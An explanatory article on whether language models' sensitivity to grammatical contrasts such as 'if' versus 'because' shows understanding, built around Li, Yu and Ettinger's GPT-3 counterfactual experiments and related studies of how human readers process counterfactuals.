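# Sensitivity to grammatical contrasts as evidence of understanding in language models: the case of GPT-3 and counterfactuals

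## Language models, grammatical contrasts and the question of understanding

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", it calculates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. Since about 2016, researchers have used these probabilities to study what language models learn about grammar. They take two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and check whether the probabilities differ too. Early studies tested details that affect whether a sentence is correct, such as "are" versus "is". Later studies tested details that change what a sentence means, such as "not", "few" and "if". One of these, *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023), reported that GPT-3 was the only one of five models to respond to the grammatical difference between "if the pets were vegetarians" and "because the pets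 are vegetarians". Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree on whether such a response is evidence that a model understands language.

### How a model assigns probabilities

A language model's probabilities come from training, not from rules of grammar written by its developers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière 2024) describes this training for next-word prediction. Developers give the model a stretch of existing text and compare its prediction with the word that follows. They then slightly adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the same context would produce a smaller error next time. The first predictions are no better than chance, but they improve over a vast number of repetitions. The model predicts tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes fragments. For example, GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling",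 "u" and "istics".

Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that base each prediction on a weighted combination of the words in the context. The weights vary with the context, so when the next word is a verb, its subject can receive a high weight even if it is many words back. This helps a model predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", where the verb must agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet".

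GPT-3 is a causal, or autoregressive, model, meaning that it predicts each word using only the words to its left. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a masked model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, chose 15% of the tokens in each training passage at random, replaced most of them with a placeholder, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. To fill the gap in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", BERT can therefore use the whole sentence, while GPT-3 can use only "The keys to the cabinet". This difference matters less if the test designer puts the critical word last, so that everything relevant comes before the gap. Even then, BERT can have information that a causal model lacks. When Ettinger (2019) tested BERT in *What BERT is not*, she added a full stop after the gap, which marked the gap as the end of the sentence.

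OpenAI presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of comparable design; the larger version of BERT had 340 million. OpenAI trained eight sizes, from 125 million parameters upward, each on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and English Wikipedia, and called the largest GPT-3. Users could give it a task in ordinary text, with a few examples or none, and without further training. In the paper's evaluations, GPT-3 correctly supplied the missing last word of a passage 86.4% of the time, compared with a previous best of 68%, but it did little better than chance on a hard test of whether one sentence implies another.

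The original GPT-3 is a base model, trained only to predict text. It continues whatever text it receives, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, therefore trained GPT-3 further. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs for the same request. The researchers used these rankings to train a separate scoring model, then adjusted GPT-3 so that its outputs scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, has the same architecture as GPT-3, but raters preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

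Models with this extra training are called instruction-tuned. Their probabilities need careful interpretation because they reflect what raters liked as well as what would come next in ordinary text. Papers of the period use "GPT-3" for models with and without this training, so a reader has to check which kind produced a given result.

### From a pair of sentences to a score

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67,000 English pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model is correct on a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The method also works on base models because it doesn't require the model to answer questions.

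In many tests the researcher holds a context fixed and compares two endings, A and B:

log P(A | context) − log P(B | context)

The upright bar means "given". If the result is positive, researchers say that the model "prefers" A. They use logarithms because an ending may consist of several tokens. The probability of the ending is the product of the token probabilities, which soon becomes tiny, whereas their logarithms are added. An ending of two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.1 and a log-probability of −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30.

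Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.12 and "is" a probability of 0.03. The natural logarithms are −2.12 and −3.51, the difference is 1.39, and "are" wins. The researcher repeats this for every item and counts the wins. All the numbers in this small example are invented:

| Context | A / B | P(A) | P(B) | Log difference | Does A win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
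| The keys to the cabinet | are / is | 0.12 | 0.03 | +1.39 | yes |
| The dog near the gates | barks / bark | 0.004 | 0.001 | +1.39 | yes |
| The letters from the lawyer | were / was | 0.050 | 0.060 | −0.18 | no |
| The window behind the chairs | is / are | 0.081 | 0.080 | +0.01 | yes |

A wins on three of the four items, so the model scores 75%, where guessing would give 50%. This score ignores the margins, so the window item, which is nearly a tie, counts as much as the keys item. One of Ettinger's tests shows how much difference the margins can make. She compared the probability of "served" after "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had" with its probability after the same words with "customer" and "waitress" swapped. Across all items of this type, the larger BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the sensible order 86.4% of the time. When she required a margin of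 more than 0.01, the figure fell to 43.2%.

A masked model doesn't produce left-to-right word probabilities that can be combined to score a sentence, so *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses a common substitute. This method hides one word at a time, takes the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden word, and sums the results. The sum is not a true probability of the sentence, but it can rank the two sentences in a pair.

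The difference in probability between two sentences isolates the effect of grammar only when the sentences carry nearly the same message. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) attribute a sentence's probability to both how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. A model may therefore give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", since people write about some "he" far more often than about a Cordelia. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, does give the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", probably because the Earth has one moon.

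Some linguists reject the method, arguing that people can recognise a bad sentence without a good one beside it. If probability reflected grammar, they say, there should be a cut-off with good sentences above it and bad ones below. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts no clean cut-off, because the probability of the message can outweigh everything else when the sentences are unrelated. They tested the account on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, and the results fit it. The reply looks sound for errors of grammar, but it does not carry over directly to the contrast between "if" and "because", where both sentences are grammatical and the messages differ on purpose.

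### Contrasts of form and contrasts of meaning

Agreement is the standard example of a contrast in form alone. "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" means the same as the correct version but is ungrammatical. Linzen and colleagues used such sentences in a pioneering 2016 study because the verb must agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". Millière recounts that their network, a type older than the transformer, did much worse than chance when four distracting nouns intervened, while BERT later handled the same task almost perfectly. Other researchers replaced the content words with random ones, making the sentences grammatical but nonsensical. Accuracy fell only a little, which makes it hard to attribute the success to familiar word combinations. By the time of GPT-3 and GPT-4, models rarely made grammatical mistakes.

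Other contrasts change what the sentence says. Examples are negation ("A robin is a", "A robin is not a"), quantifiers ("most robins", "few robins"), exchanged roles ("the tiger punched the panther", "the panther punched the tiger") and the choice between "if" and "because". Both versions are correct English, but different continuations fit them, so the researcher offers the same two endings after each context and checks whether the model's preference changes. After "Because the pets are vegetarians", the model should prefer an ending with cabbages to one with fish. "If the pets were vegetarians" suggests that they are not, so when the next sentence begins "In fact", the model should prefer fish.

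A model is sensitive to the feature being tested if that feature causes a change in its output. The term doesn't imply any particular mechanism, and a sensitive model can still be wrong. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), for example, found that models were significantly less accurate on negated prompts than on positive ones, even though adding the negation shifted the balance between the two answers in a consistent direction.

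Researchers thought that contrasts of meaning bore on understanding because word association alone often gives the wrong answer. "Robin" is associated with "bird" whether or not "not" stands between them. When Ettinger tested BERT on simple sentences like these, it preferred the true ending in 100% of the affirmative cases and 0% of the negative ones. BERT had learned the association but did not use the negation. Another reason is that people use grammar to get from words to meaning, not as an end in itself, as Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* Registering the difference between "is" and "are" is therefore no evidence that a model can take that step, whereas a model whose expectations change when the tiger and the panther swap places in a sentence has at least done something the step requires.

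The evidence also suggests that form is easier for models than meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tracked how models learn constructions of the "not to mention" type during training. Models with about 400 million parameters learned what the constructions mean, but much later than they learned the form. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) found higher scores on form than on meaning in three families of models with seven or eight billion parameters, using every method of measurement it tried. However, its meaning pairs ("A whisk adds air to a mixture" against "A cup adds air to a mixture") test knowledge of objects more than knowledge of grammar, so the comparison is imperfect.

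Success on a contrast of meaning can have more than one explanation. BERT did well on a few more natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and Ettinger thought this was most likely because such remarks are common in the training text. Success can also come from a lexical cue, a context word that makes another word more likely regardless of the surrounding grammar, as "vegetarians" does for "cabbages". *CxMP* (2026), a set of minimal pairs that tests what constructions mean, replaced familiar words with invented ones to reduce the help they gave. The models' scores dropped substantially, but people's did not.

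### The dispute

Current models are far more capable than GPT-3. In the main test of *Not What You Meant* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol applied four different stipulated meanings of negation without an error. It is still disputed whether understanding can be inferred from sensitivity to grammatical contrasts.

One side holds that scale gives models a real command of meaning. What a sentence says affects what comes next, so a program that predicts well enough must in some way register what the sentence says. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) treats skilled use as what matters and notes that children use language in sophisticated ways before they can explicitly judge sentences. Denning and colleagues add that critics often fault models for lacking common sense, logic or experience of the world, which in people are distinct from language processing. This side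 also thinks that calling what models do "pattern matching" settles little. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) grants that almost anything a model does is pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as one likes, and asks what kind of patterns models learn. It concludes from tasks modelled on invented languages that some outputs are easier to explain by the plausibility of a meaning than by the plausibility of a string of words.

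The other side holds that scale brings finer statistical matching. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) describes the models as probabilistic analysers of strings of words, and human language as a computational system that works in a fundamentally different way. An older argument is that text alone cannot teach meaning. In a thought experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells, a highly intelligent octopus taps an undersea cable, learns the patterns in two people's messages, and eventually passes for one of them without having encountered the things they write about. On this argument, if the octopus does not know what the messages mean, a larger model trained on more text would not understand them either. Brown and colleagues likewise listed GPT-3's lack of contact with the world outside text among its limitations, and they expected scaling up pure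 prediction to hit limits at some point. For those who hold this view, a model that responds differently to "if" and "because" has learned only that different words tend to follow them.

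## What counterfactual sentences convey and how people read them

"If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" is a counterfactual conditional, an "if" sentence whose grammar suggests that its condition is false. The "if" part is the antecedent, and the other part is the consequent. English speakers read the sentence as a claim about what would happen if cats were vegetarians, and they also conclude that cats are not vegetarians. This conclusion is called the falsity inference. The vegetarian pets test by Li and colleagues relies on it, so it matters how firmly the grammar supports the inference and how reliably people draw it.

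### Truth in the closest worlds

The standard theory of what counterfactuals claim comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and ranks them by their similarity to the actual world. Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg, in *Alternatives in counterfactuals*, give truth conditions that combine the two versions:

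"If A were true, C would be true" is true in a world w if and only if C holds in all the A-worlds (worlds where A holds) closest to w.

An A-world is a world where A is true. In "If cats were vegetarians, families would feed them cabbages", A is "cats are vegetarians", and the relevant A-worlds are those where everything else stays as it is, as far as that change permits. Families still keep cats, and cabbages are still vegetables. The sentence is true if families feed their cats cabbages in all of these worlds. A world where cats are vegetarians and cabbages are extinct is further from ours, so it doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

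The "if" of elementary logic doesn't capture the meaning of counterfactuals, because it makes a conditional true whenever its antecedent is false. On that reading, "If cats were vegetarians, they would eat only steak" would be true. The closeness of possible worlds also explains why adding a detail to the antecedent can reverse a counterfactual. "If this match were struck, it would light" and "If this match were struck and wet, it would not light" can both be true, because the closest worlds where someone strikes the match are worlds where it is dry.

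Some experiments challenge the closest-worlds theory. Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018) described a light that is on whenever two switches are in the same position. Of the people who judged "If switch A or switch B was down, the light would be off", 69% called it true. Only 22% did so when the antecedent was "If switch A and switch B were not both up", which is equivalent in standard logic. Romoli and colleagues replicated the main effects, but they attribute them to the word "not" and keep the theory. In *New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals*, McHugh and Klochowicz (2024) tested a rule of inference that is valid under the theory, and half of their participants rejected it in at least one scenario. These disputes don't affect simple cases like the cats, where any plausible theory favours cabbages over fish.

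### Past tense without past time

English marks counterfactuals with past-tense forms that do not refer to the past. For example, "If cats were vegetarians" is about cats now. To explain this, Sabine Iatridou proposed in *The Grammatical Ingredients of Counterfactuality* (2000) that the past tense has a more general meaning than "earlier". On her account, it usually separates the time under discussion from the present, but in a counterfactual it separates the worlds under discussion from the actual one. A counterfactual about the past therefore needs two layers of past. In "If Joanne had remembered her umbrella", one layer places the event earlier and the other marks it as unreal.

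English marking of counterfactuals is sometimes ambiguous. "If the pets were vegetarians" could also begin an ordinary guess about the past, as in "If the pets were vegetarians, that explains the leftover fish". The reader can be sure only on reaching "would" in the consequent. German uses different verb forms, "wären" for the counterfactual and "waren" for the plain past.

Chinese marks the difference between counterfactual and other conditionals less than English does. Li and colleagues note that the same Chinese conditional can mean "if it had rained today" or "if it rains today", and the reader has to decide from context or general knowledge. Chinese speakers can still think about what might have been, so a model's response to "if ... were" is evidence about how it handles English grammar. A similar test in Chinese would have to rely on other clues.

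### A strong expectation, not an entailment

A sentence entails whatever must be true if the sentence is true. The inference that a counterfactual's if-clause is false is not an entailment, as the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson showed in 1951. In his example, a doctor says that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would show just the symptoms that he does show. The doctor is giving a reason to think that Jones did take arsenic. If the sentence entailed that he did not, it would contradict the conclusion it is meant to support, but the remark makes sense.

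The closest-worlds theory gives the same result. No world is closer to ours than our own, so if Jones did take arsenic, the closest world in which he took it is the actual one. He has the symptoms there, so the counterfactual and its antecedent are both true. The inference that the antecedent is false must therefore come from something other than the truth conditions.

A counterfactual may convey that its antecedent is false through implicature, a conclusion that listeners draw from a speaker's choice of words. "Some of my plants survived" suggests that not all did, because a speaker who knew that all had survived would normally say so. Similarly, a speaker who says what would follow if Jones had taken arsenic has avoided the more informative statement that he took it. The falsity of the antecedent may instead be a presupposition, something that a speaker takes for granted, as "Who drank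 my coffee?" takes for granted that somebody did. On the presupposition account described in *Understanding Counterfactuality* (Kulakova and Nieuwland, 2016), the verb forms signal that the speaker knows the antecedent to be false, so the listener doesn't mistake it for a lie or an error. A listener who did not know it was false can infer this from the verb forms.

According to Grosz in *Emojis and conditionals*, implicature has long been the dominant view, though Zakkou argued in 2019 that the case against presupposition is inconclusive. Grosz adds evidence for presupposition from emojis. A sad face after "Who drank my coffee?" can express regret that somebody drank it, but a sad face after "Some of my plants survived" is odd, even though the writer has lost some plants. Emojis thus seem to comment on presuppositions but not on implicatures. A sad face works after "If I had not ordered the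 tofu, I would have loved this place", apparently because the writer did order the tofu. But the writer could equally be sad about not loving the restaurant, so this example alone does not settle much.

Grosz also points out that "If he had been late" suggests that he was not late, whereas "If he were late" may suggest only that he is unlikely to be late. The test sentence about pets uses the weaker form, "were".

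Suppose a text continues "In fact, people feed the pets with", and the next word is either fish or cabbages. After "Because the pets are vegetarians", fish is close to a contradiction, since a "because" clause commits the speaker to its truth. After "If the pets were vegetarians", fish is only the more likely ending. The reader has to make two uncertain inferences, first that the pets are not vegetarians and then that people feed them fish, though many animals that eat meat also eat vegetables. Cabbages would not contradict the "if" sentence. The speaker might be arguing, like Anderson's doctor, that if the pets were vegetarians, people would feed them cabbages, and that in fact people do.

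A test that accepts only fish after "if" therefore measures a strong expectation rather than a logical truth. Such expectations are still worth measuring because ordinary communication depends on them, but there is no reason to assume that people would score 100%. Kulakova and Nieuwland describe a study by Thompson and Byrne that asked people directly what counterfactuals implied. Only about half chose the opposite facts for arbitrary sentences, such as one about where Tom would have gone if Sarah had gone to Moose Jaw. The figure rose to 67% for sentences about causes and definitions, such as one about what would have happened to butter if it had been heated. People may be more cautious when asked directly than they are in conversation, so these figures may underestimate how often they draw the inference.

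### Reading about vegetarian cats

The cat example comes from Ferguson and Sanford's 2008 eye-movement study, *Anomalies in Real and Counterfactual Worlds*. They ran three experiments, each with 36 students at the University of Glasgow. An eye-tracker recorded how long the students looked at each part of a short passage and when they looked back. In the first experiment, the opening sentence was either about hungry cats or "If cats were vegetarians they would be cheaper for owners to look after". In the next sentence, families could feed their cat a bowl of carrots. Some of the passages about hungry cats had a bowl of fish instead.

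After reading about hungry cats, students spent 296 milliseconds on their first reading of "fish and" and 327 on "carrots and". After reading about vegetarian cats, they spent 328 milliseconds on "carrots and", so supposing that cats were vegetarian did not remove the initial delay. It did remove the later difficulty. While reading the rest of the sentence, students looked back 32% of the time when carrots were fed to hungry cats and 9% of the time when they were fed to vegetarian cats.

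In the second experiment, Ferguson and Sanford checked whether the word "vegetarians" was influencing readers by association. They put it in both contexts, using "Evolution dictates that cats are carnivores and cows are vegetarians" as the factual one, and added a condition in which vegetarian cats were fed fish. First reading times no longer differed. Instead, readers at first looked back more often from "carrots" than from "fish" in both contexts. A moment later, they looked back more after whichever food did not fit the context. The third experiment replaced "could feed" with "would feed", and the delay in first reading returned. In the context where cats were vegetarians, readers spent 324 milliseconds on "carrots and" on first reading and 285 on "fish and". Ferguson and Sanford concluded that readers briefly check each statement against the real world before fitting it into the imagined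 one.

Nieuwland and Martin (2012), in *If the real world were irrelevant, so to speak*, suspected that "carrots" might be harder to read because of word association alone, since "cat", "feed" and "fish" go together. They also pointed out that vegetarian cats would not necessarily eat carrots, because the supposition rules out meat but owners might buy something else. Ferguson's own plausibility ratings support Nieuwland and Martin, with the carrot endings averaging 3.6 out of 5 and the real-world endings 4.6.

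For their experiment, they wrote Spanish sentences about history in which the context strongly suggested one word. One began "If NASA had not developed its Apollo Project" and went on to say that the first country to land on the moon would have been Russia or America, depending on the version. The factual version began "Because NASA developed its Apollo Project". In a preliminary test, other students guessed the intended word 68% of the time in the counterfactual sentences and 65% of the time in the factual ones. The main experiment recorded electrical activity at the scalp and measured the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected or hard to fit into its context.

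False endings produced a larger N400 than true ones across 120 sets of sentences and 27 readers, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of sentence. "America" was the harder word after the counterfactual opening, even though it is historically correct and strongly associated with NASA, Apollo and the moon. Kulakova and Nieuwland report a similar result for absurd suppositions. After "If dogs had gills", readers found the claim that Dobermans would breathe under water no harder to process than a true sentence about tuna.

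A sample of 27 readers is too small to rule out a small delay, and alternative history may be easier to imagine than vegetarian cats. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because knowledge and association seem to slow people when the context leaves the next word fairly open, and the delay can disappear when the context points to one word. The early delay may therefore reflect weak context more than any general difficulty with counterfactuals.

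### From the supposition back to the facts

In those experiments the reader stayed inside the imagined world. A test of the falsity inference has to bring the reader back to reality, as the pets test does with "In fact". The closest human equivalent is *Eye movements reveal rapid concurrent access to factual and counterfactual interpretations* (Ferguson, 2012). Students at the University of Kent read either that if Joanne had remembered her umbrella, she would have avoided the rain, or that because she had remembered it, she had avoided the rain. They then read that her hair was wet, or dry, by the time she arrived at school. They knew nothing else about Joanne, so they could tell which ending fit only from the grammar of the first sentence.

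The first of two experiments, each with 36 readers, gave a curious result. After "if", readers spent longer on their first reading of the correct word, "wet" (277 milliseconds), than on the incorrect "dry" (242). But they looked back from "dry" 21% of the time and from "wet" only 10%. They had noticed the problem at once and gone back to check. The second experiment added the missing combination, "because" with "wet":

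| Opening | Joanne's hair | Fits? | First reading (ms) | Looks back | Total reading (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Because she had remembered | dry | yes | 246 | 18.6% | 322 |
| Because she had remembered | wet | no | 289 | 18.5% | 443 |
| If she had remembered | wet | yes | 266 | 14.1% | 367 |
| If she had remembered | dry | no | 263 | 23.5% | 345 |

The wrong word added 121 milliseconds of total reading time after "because" but none after "if", where the only sign that readers noticed it was that they looked back at earlier text. Ferguson concluded that readers quickly infer the facts but keep the imagined version available too, so neither ending is wholly unexpected. Kulakova and Nieuwland find this explanation intriguing but unproven, since conditionals might just be harder to read than factual sentences, or readers might have trouble switching from an imagined scenario back to reality.

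A study of brain responses by Ferguson and Cane suggests that switching from a counterfactual sentence to a factual one is hard for readers. Its passages opened with a clause such as "If David had been wearing his glasses" or "Because David had been wearing his glasses". When both sentences were factual, all readers showed a larger N400 to a word that did not fit. When both were counterfactual, only readers with a high working-memory capacity showed this effect. No such effect appeared in either group when a factual sentence followed a counterfactual one, as in the pets test, though people completed such passages correctly when they had enough time.

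Other evidence suggests that counterfactual marking can take effect quickly. Stewart and colleagues gave people the sentence "If Darren had been athletic, he could have tried out for the rugby team". People read the word "athletic" faster if the text had already said that Darren was not athletic than if it had said that he was. They did not slow down in this way when the plain version, "If Darren was athletic", clashed with the text. People evidently expect the antecedent of a "had been" conditional to be false. Kulakova and Nieuwland are more cautious overall. They conclude that tasks that ask people about a counterfactual afterwards consistently show that people can retrieve both the supposition and the implied facts, but that no study has directly shown that people work out both while reading.

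### Interference in people and in models

Interference from word association doesn't by itself prove that a model fails to understand counterfactuals, though critics sometimes treat it as proof. By that standard, many human readers wouldn't understand them either. People who had just read that cats were vegetarians slowed down at the word "carrots", and readers initially spent longer on the correct ending about Joanne's hair than on the wrong one.

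But the human results don't excuse every model error. Interference mostly slowed people by tens of milliseconds, and they usually recovered within the same sentence. A model that gives "cabbages" the higher probability after "If the pets were vegetarians" has favored the less expected ending rather than being slow to reach the right one. Whether this is worse than human performance depends on whether a next-word probability corresponds to a reader's first reaction, which is also unreliable after a switch from supposition to fact, or to a considered answer, on which people do better. It would be more serious if a model's preference stayed the same when "because" replaced "if", since even the readers in Ferguson's experiments responded differently to the two.

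The human studies can't be used to set a pass mark for models either, because their results are in milliseconds and microvolts, whereas the model tests count the items on which one ending scores higher than another. Human readers also differ. Working memory made a difference in Ferguson and Cane's study, and Kulakova and Nieuwland (2016), in *Pragmatic skills predict online counterfactual comprehension*, found that a person's skill at working out what speakers mean predicted how their N400 responded to counterfactuals.

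## The GPT-3 counterfactual experiments

Li, Yu and Ettinger turned Ferguson's passages about vegetarian cats and forgotten umbrellas into tests for language models. They first presented the work in a December 2022 workshop paper subtitled "Do language models need world knowledge for causal understanding?" A revised version appeared in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference.

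Other researchers had tested models on counterfactual text, but Li and colleagues objected that the existing datasets did not systematically control lexical cues or world knowledge. In a text about vegetarian cats, a model might predict "cabbages" as their food only because of the lexical cue "vegetarians", or "fish" because so much of its training text connects cats with fish. Li and colleagues designed three experiments to separate these influences from that of grammar.

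### Models and scoring

The five models were GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with an improved training procedure, and MPNet combines BERT's gap-filling with predicting words in a shuffled order. Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that they identify as text-davinci-003, and the smallest versions of the other four models.

They scored each item by comparing the log-probabilities of two endings, and their tables give the percentage of items on which one particular ending was more probable. In Experiments 1 and 2, that ending fits the imagined world, such as "cabbages" for vegetarian cats. In Experiment 3, it fits the real world, such as "fish" for pets that are not really vegetarians. A low percentage can therefore be a good result. For example, a model that gives "cabbages" the higher probability on 2.5% of items about ordinary cats is right on the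 other 97.5%.

A model that preferred "cabbages" in every context would score 100% on the items about vegetarian cats without using the context at all. Li and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the difference between contexts, and they separately checked how often a model was right in both versions of the same item.

### Two sources of sentences

Each experiment used a small set of items from a human study and a large synthetic set. The small set for Experiments 1 and 2 came from Ferguson and Sanford, who wrote 32 passages in four versions each (128 items). The small set for Experiment 3 came from Ferguson, who wrote 24 passages in four versions each (96 items). On the small sets, one passage therefore accounts for about three percentage points in the first two experiments and about four in the third.

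Ferguson designed these passages for eye-tracking. She matched the two groups of endings for length and frequency, so that neither group would be easier to read simply because its words were more common. This matching also makes the comparison between endings fairer when testing language models, which tend to assign higher probabilities to common words.

Li and colleagues made the synthetic sets from templates. They began with pairs of linked events, such as liking a food and feeding it to someone, and put them into a frame like this one:

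If ANIMAL liked vegetables, PEOPLE would feed them with FOOD.

For each slot, they then listed nouns that suited the verb and agreed with world knowledge. Cats, lions and tigers could fill the first slot, for example, because they eat meat. They also varied the grammar, changing "would feed" to "might feed" or moving the whole sentence into the past. This produced 10,720 items for the first experiment and 12,960 sentences for the third.

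A single template can produce many items. One with ten animals, five kinds of owner, four pairs of foods and three verb forms (invented numbers) would yield 600, so the large totals don't represent thousands of unrelated situations. Some of the sentences are also strange, such as "If cats were greens", which the paper itself gives as an example of a substitution. Li and colleagues acknowledge that generating items on this scale made the sentences less natural and limited their complexity.

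The two kinds of set also differ in the strength of their lexical cues. "Vegetarians" is closely associated with "cabbages", whereas the human-study passages tend to have looser associations, such as "language skills" with "talk". This difference mattered in Experiment 3.

### Experiment 1: overriding world knowledge

The first experiment tested whether a supposition could overcome what a model had learned about the real world. The synthetic items had three versions, all with the same second sentence, "Families would feed cats with", followed by "fish" or "cabbages":

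| Context | First sentence | Ending that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. | cabbages |
| Factual | Because cats are carnivores, people love them. | fish |
| None | (omitted) | fish |

The version without context shows the model's baseline preference. In this case it also measures world knowledge, since a model that has learned what cats eat should prefer fish.

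One passage from the human study supposes that cats had developed language skills like humans. Judith then listens to her cat "talk" or "meow". In the factual version, the first sentence describes what cats do "if" they are bored. Because both versions contain "if", the model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

The results below show the percentage of items on which each model preferred the ending that fits the imagined world ("cabbages" or "talk"). Higher is better after the counterfactual context, and lower is better in the other columns.

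| Model | Synthetic: counterfactual | Synthetic: factual | Synthetic: none | Human-study: counterfactual | Human-study: factual | Human-study: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 68.8 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 15.6 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 26.5 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 53.1 | 34.4 | 40.6 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 14.3 | 35.2 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 31.2 |

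Every model preferred the imagined-world ending more often after the counterfactual context than after the factual one. On the synthetic set, the difference was 68.8 points for GPT-3, 51.3 for MPNet, 34.9 for RoBERTa, 24.2 for GPT-2 and 19.9 for BERT. GPT-3's lead over MPNet came mostly from the factual items, where GPT-3 almost never chose the imagined-world ending. On the counterfactual items it was only 4.4 points ahead.

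BERT's result is weaker than the difference between its two contexts suggests. It preferred cabbages on 34.2% of the synthetic items when they supposed that cats were vegetarians, and on 35.2% when they gave no context. The supposition did not raise BERT's preference for cabbages, and the whole difference arose because the factual sentence lowered that preference.

Li and colleagues also concluded, more surprisingly, that models with better knowledge of real-world facts are better at following a context that contradicts them. GPT-3 had the strongest preference for the real-world ending without a context and for the imagined ending after a counterfactual. The other models don't follow this pattern on the synthetic set. GPT-2 was second-best without a context but preferred the imagined ending only 53.7% of the time after a counterfactual, while RoBERTa was worst without a context but preferred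 the imagined ending 61.4% of the time after a counterfactual.

Li and colleagues also compared individual items within each model. They measured world knowledge as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two endings without a context, and the strength of the counterfactual preference as the same difference after the counterfactual context. The two measures were strongly correlated in every model, with coefficients between 0.61 and 0.91. GPT-3's coefficients were 0.70 on the human-study set and 0.74 on the synthetic set.

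The meaning of this correlation depends on the order of subtraction. The paper describes both measures as the difference between the imagined-world ending and the real-world ending, in that order. On the cat items, this gives:

baseline = log P(cabbages | no context) − log P(fish | no context)

after supposition = log P(cabbages | counterfactual) − log P(fish | counterfactual)

Suppose one item has a baseline of −4 and another has −1, so the model is much surer about fish in the first. If the counterfactual sentence adds 3 to both, the results are −1 and +2. The correlation is perfect, but the model overrides its knowledge only on the item where it was weak. If Li and colleagues subtracted in the order they describe, a positive correlation shows that baseline preferences persist after a supposition, which is close to the opposite of their conclusion. Their reading would follow only if they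 reversed the first subtraction, so that a larger number meant stronger knowledge of the real world.

They contrast their conclusion with earlier evidence that large models have trouble departing from memorised text when told to end a famous quotation differently. They suggest that world knowledge may help when it comes with a clear structural cue such as "if". Because the correlation is uncertain, this suggestion rests mainly on GPT-3's performance, and results from a single model can't show that knowledge was the reason.

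### Experiment 2: returning to reality

The synthetic contexts in Experiment 1 differed in vocabulary as well as grammar. The counterfactual sentence contained "vegetarians" and the factual one "carnivores", so a model could have succeeded by using that word difference alone. Ferguson and Sanford had dealt with this problem by putting "vegetarians" in both contexts. Li and colleagues instead kept the counterfactual sentence and changed the text that followed it.

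The first sentence was "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", and the second now began "In reality, families feed cats with". The fitting ending was fish, even though the word "vegetarians" was still a cue for cabbages. A model that relied on this cue would still choose cabbages, while one that used the rest of the text should switch to fish.

The figures are again the percentages of items on which the model preferred the imagined-world ending. The columns headed "imagined" repeat the counterfactual results from Experiment 1. A high figure is good in those columns, and a low figure is good in the columns headed "reality".

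| Model | Synthetic: imagined | Synthetic: reality | Human-study: imagined | Human-study: reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3 | 28.0 | 68.8 | 56.2 |
| MPNet | 66.9 | 58.1 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| RoBERTa | 61.4 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| GPT-2 | 53.7 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.9 |

On the synthetic set, GPT-3's preference for cabbages fell by 43.3 points. MPNet's fell by 8.8, RoBERTa's by 4.1 and GPT-2's by 1.8, while BERT's rose by 5.2. Li and colleagues concluded that most of the models largely followed simple lexical cues and that GPT-3 was somewhat more sensitive to other details of the text.

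GPT-3 does not stand out in this way on the human-study set. Its imagined-world endings fell from 22 to 18 out of 32, so it was still wrong more often than right after "In reality". RoBERTa's fell from 17 to 12, which was a slightly larger drop and a better final score. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have done better on the synthetic set because the misleading cue was further from the missing word, and they tested the effect of distance in a follow-up.

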